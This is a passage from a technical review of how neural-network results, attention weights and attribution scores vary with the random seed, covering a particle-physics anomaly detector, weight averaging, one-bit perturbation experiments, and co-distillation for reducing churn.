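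Six seeds are enough to show a large difference in spread. Without the mass term, Z_eff was 2.69 in all six runs. The AUC also shows one clear difference, but it goes against the paper's conclusion, because diffusion made the full model less reproducible on this measure. The AUC ranged from 0.533 to 0.627 for the full model and from 0.668 to 0.680 without diffusion, and the F-test gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The F-test is sensitive to departures from normality, but the widths of the two ranges differ nearly eightfold.

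A gauge cannot explain any of these differences, because the score depends on the reconstruction rather than on z.

Two runs with equal Z_eff can still disagree about individual collisions, just as two models with equal accuracy can disagree on individual examples. The paper does not report how strongly the scores of the same events correlate across seeds. Calculating this correlation would test measurement stability directly and require no further training.

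### Stability and the mass term

The variant without the mass term was the most repeatable and had the highest Z_eff, but Patel and Dorigo reject it because, they argue, it relies on mass, an easy and consistent cue. As evidence, they report that its advantage in significance shrank when they adjusted its scores afterwards to remove the dependence on mass. The correlations in the table support their argument less well, since the variant's +0.07 is closer to zero than the full model's −0.10. But a model that favours a narrow range of masses can still have a correlation near zero.

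Mass is also a real property of this signal, because some of its jets come from W bosons and have masses around 80 to 100 GeV. The mass term therefore imposes a requirement of the later analysis rather than correcting a false reading of the collisions, and the physicists accept a lower Z_eff in return. That requirement does not justify the KL term or diffusion, because removing either one raised Z_eff and also brought the correlation with mass closer to zero.

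Physicists can test such choices in simulation, where the right answer is known. They can run the full search on background alone and count how often it finds a false peak, or add a known number of signal events and check whether the search recovers that number with each seed. The W′ events already serve as an injected signal for the AUC and Z_eff, but they represent only one kind of new particle. An anomaly detector meant for unknown particles would need the same test with several other kinds, including some whose jets have unremarkable masses.

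## Attention weights and attribution scores, and training runs to agree

A doctor who receives a prediction based on a patient's notes may want to know which words led to it. Researchers try to find this out with attention weights and attribution scores, which give each part of an input a number for how much it mattered to the output. These numbers can also change with the seed, even when the prediction stays the same.

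### Scoring the parts of an input

An attention layer combines the words of a text. If hₜ is the representation of word t, the layer computes

Σₜ αₜhₜ, with αₜ ≥ 0 and Σₜ αₜ = 1,

and the head predicts from this weighted average. Researchers often read αₜ as the importance of word t, but the network's outputs do not determine it. If two words have the same representation, any split of the weight between them gives the same average. Words in one sentence can come close to this, because a word's representation usually carries information about its neighbours.

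Gradient attribution scores feature i by ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score f changes with that feature. Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how much the class score drops. LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. All three depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so a gauge transformation, which changes the network's internal parameters but not the function it computes, leaves their results unchanged.

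### Different words from different seeds

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, an early study of the problem, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with ten seeds each on tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital notes. The networks were tiny by current standards. For convolutional networks, accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the task. In one example, two networks trained with different seeds classified a text correctly with high confidence but gave most of their attention weight to completely different words. Attribution scores from gradients and LIME also varied with the seed.

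They report that, on average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differ between seeds, which may overstate the change. Their plots compare the top 20 per cent of words from two runs by Jaccard distance, which is the share of words selected in either run that were selected in only one. If the 40 to 60 per cent is also a Jaccard distance, only 25 to 43 per cent of one run's top words were missing from the other's. Two random selections would have a distance of 89 per cent.

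### Averaging the weights during training

Their remedy, aggressive stochastic weight averaging, keeps a running average of the network's weights and updates it after every batch of examples. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the average replaces the current weights and training continues from there.

For the convolutional networks, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72 per cent on average. On the diabetes notes, the standard deviation fell from 2.26 to 0.25 points, but mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4 to 85.9 per cent. The attention weights also became more alike. On one data set, the relative entropy between two runs' weights p and q, Σ p log(p/q), fell by about 60 per cent.

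Relative entropy can fall without better agreement about which words matter. It is 1.76 between the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but only 0.08 between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), although the top word differs within both pairs. Flatter attention therefore looks more stable, but flattening cannot fully explain the improvement, because the Jaccard distances for gradients and LIME also fell.

The method also shrinks the training steps. Suppose the weights move steadily by a distance d during epoch e. The new values make up 1/e of the running average and lie d/2 from the starting point on average, so the running average moves by only about d/(2e). The network keeps half of its movement in the first epoch but only a fortieth in the twentieth. Some of the stability may come from these smaller steps, so ordinary training with a falling learning rate would have been a useful control.

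Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tried the method on image classifiers. The original version never reached reasonable accuracy because its steps shrank too quickly. Their modified version did, but its outputs varied as much as under ordinary training. They reported no figures for this attempt and did not measure attention or attributions. Their networks trained for 500 epochs from random weights, whereas the text classifiers trained for 20 epochs from pretrained word vectors. The attempt suggests that the method does not work everywhere, but it does not refute the results on text.

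### One bit of one weight

To find the cause of variation between runs, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time and fixing all the others, with 100 runs for each source. The sources included small calculation differences in the graphics processor's software, which no seed controls. In the most extreme test, they changed only one randomly chosen initial weight between runs, by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

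| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| Processor software | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6 |

Changing a single bit produced about as much variation as changing the seed. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but the final accuracies were 90.0 and 90.1 per cent.

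Training amplifies such differences only in networks with hidden layers. In a linear classifier, changing one bit changed no predictions, because the loss has no separate minima and both runs converge to the same solution. With one fully connected hidden layer, two runs disagreed on 23.4 per cent of images after a one-bit change, compared with 24.9 per cent when everything varied. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, where the figures were 0.30 and 0.56 per cent.

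*The Butterfly Effect* shows that this sensitivity fades quickly. A tiny disturbance at the start of training reliably separated two runs, but the same disturbance 0.5 per cent of the way through had much less effect. Sharing the early part of training still does not make runs agree. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as they did without the shared epochs, probably because each later step added a new disturbance.

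The source of randomness matters in some experiments. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found that fixing only the initial weights lowered disagreement between runs on CIFAR-10 from 8.0 to 5.7 per cent. If any small difference between runs were enough to cause the full disagreement, fixing the weights should have changed almost nothing. When they fixed every seed, runs on CPUs were identical, but runs on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7 per cent of images, so recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce a reading.

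A run with higher test accuracy is not necessarily a better source of explanations. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) reports results from training a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.03 on an unlimited supply of similar images. The seed mostly changes which images a network gets wrong, with little effect on the total number of errors.

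### Averaging outputs and attributions

Summers and Dinneen could not reduce the variation by changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training, but averaging predictions helped. They raised and lowered the learning rate in five cycles within one run, saved the network after each cycle and averaged the five sets of predictions. They also averaged predictions over flipped and shifted copies of each image. Together, these steps cut disagreement from 10.7 to 4.6 per cent with no extra training, but each prediction requires more computation.

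Two classifiers can agree on every label and still have different attributions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that their gradients can be unrelated almost everywhere. For example, take two features between −1 and 1 and the score f = x₁, where a positive score means "yes". The gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. Now define g as x₂ + 2 when x₁ is positive and x₂ − 2 when it is negative. The sign of g always matches that of f, but its gradient is (0, 1) except at the boundary, so all the credit goes to the second feature, which never affects the label. A continuous network can approximate g by replacing the jump with a steep slope.

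Trained networks can show a milder form of this. On a data set for detecting seizures, 24 networks trained with different seeds all agreed on the label for 94 per cent of test cases. But explanations of the same case from two networks had, on average, only 0.6 of a feature in common among their five highest-scoring features. Explanations of two different cases from one network overlapped slightly more. On a census data set, two networks shared about four of their top five features for the same case.

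Black and colleagues found that averaging the gradients of several networks made attributions more repeatable. Averaging works because an input feature means the same thing in every run, unlike an unaligned hidden coordinate. On German credit data, the correlation between two networks' attributions was 0.28. Averages over 15 networks should correlate at about 0.85, by the formula for averaged seeds in the section on single coordinates. The average gradient is the gradient of the average score, so it explains the ensemble rather than any one of its members.

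In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared attributions only between networks that predicted the same class for an input. Using 100 networks for each source of randomness, they still found disagreement under all four attribution methods they tried. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between top-ranked features more than changing the data order or the dropout randomness. On images, the differences between sources were small. They suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images because images have more features, but two random selections of 10 per cent of the features share 10 per cent of their members on average, regardless of the number of features.

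Coarser measurements tend to vary less between seeds. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), networks that plan delivery routes agreed across four seeds on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 81 to 99 per cent of the time in most variants, but only about 63 per cent in others. Part of this increase is due to chance agreement, which is more likely when there are fewer options.

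An attribution method can also have its own random seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separated the effects of this seed and the training seed for SHAP, which uses sampling to estimate each feature's average contribution to a prediction. Changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the sampling seed on two small data sets, but the sampling seed mattered more on two larger ones. LIME also samples, so some of the LIME variation that Madhyastha and Jain measured may come from sampling rather than training.

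### Training two networks to agree

Another approach is to reward agreement between runs during training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues call the share of test inputs on which two runs predict different classes "churn". They define a network's confidence as the gap between its two highest class probabilities, and prove that two runs can disagree on an input only if the absolute differences between their class probabilities add up to more than the smaller of their confidences. If one run gives (0.55, 0.45) and another gives (0.48, 0.52), the differences add up to 0.14 and the smaller confidence is 0.04, so the runs can disagree, and in this case they do. If both confidences were 0.8, differences adding up to 0.14 could not change the predicted class.

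Training can therefore reduce churn by making predictions more confident or by bringing the probabilities closer together. The entropy regulariser does the first by minimising

(1 − α)L(w) + (α/n) Σᵢ H(f(xᵢ; w)),

where L is the ordinary loss of a network with weights w, f gives its class probabilities, and H is their entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Co-distillation trains two networks together and minimises

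L(w₁) + L(w₂) + (β/n) Σᵢ [KL(f₁(xᵢ)‖f₂(xᵢ)) + KL(f₂(xᵢ)‖f₁(xᵢ))],

where KL(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p and q. After training, one of the two networks is enough. The table shows churn in per cent for ten independent runs of each method.

| Images | Ordinary training | Entropy regulariser | Co-distillation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 17.1 |
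| ImageNet | 15.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| iNaturalist | 27.0 | 25.8 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| SVHN | 14.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 7.8 |

Together, the two methods removed 22 to 46 per cent of the churn, nearly all of it through co-distillation. Accuracy rose slightly on every data set, but training took twice as much computation.

These figures compare networks from separate pairs, which were not trained to agree with each other. The networks may still agree because the penalty pulls each one towards its pair's average, and an average of two networks varies less between runs than a single network does. Consistent with this, churn after co-distillation was close to that of a two-network ensemble on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

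More accurate networks also disagree less because they make fewer errors, but accuracy does not fully explain the benefit of co-distillation. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the number of changed predictions per error from about 0.95 with ordinary training to 0.80. Removing weight decay raised churn from 5.7 to 8.4 per cent, but errors rose almost in proportion, so accuracy explains most of that change.

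### From agreeing outputs to agreeing explanations

Training runs with lower churn can still disagree in their internal readings. Networks with identical outputs can have different representations (see the section on unused information) and different attention weights. In Yang and Park's experiment with city maps, matching a teacher's outputs did not pass on the benefits of the teacher's representation.

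Attribution scores are more likely than attention weights to agree between training runs, because they depend only on the input-output function. If two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on an image and on a copy with one part hidden, their occlusion scores for that part differ by at most 2ε. However, co-distillation penalises disagreement only on the training images, which do not normally include such copies. A natural extension would be to penalise disagreement on the copies too.

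Two networks with nearly identical scores can still have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a network's score changes the score by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10. Trained networks may be smoother than this, so co-distillation might still bring their gradients closer together.

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured explanations or probes after co-distillation or a similar loss. Such an experiment would need to compare feature rankings as well as raw gradients, because the entropy regulariser can make gradients look more alike by shrinking them. For two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score behind it. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that factor about nine times smaller. This also shrinks any difference between two runs' gradients, even if the runs disagree about the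 features as much as before.

The nearest studies address agreement between attribution methods or between kinds of model, rather than between seeds. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) added a loss that makes different attribution methods agree more closely on one network. On housing data, agreement between two gradient methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that different kinds of model had different attributions even where their predictions matched.

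*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) supplied explanations along with the training labels. Ten models trained this way made very similar predictions, and the researchers concluded that the models most probably used the same reasons. Matching predictions are weak evidence for that, as the example with f and g shows. The researchers also found that these models had learned the supplied reasons better than ordinary models did, which is stronger evidence.
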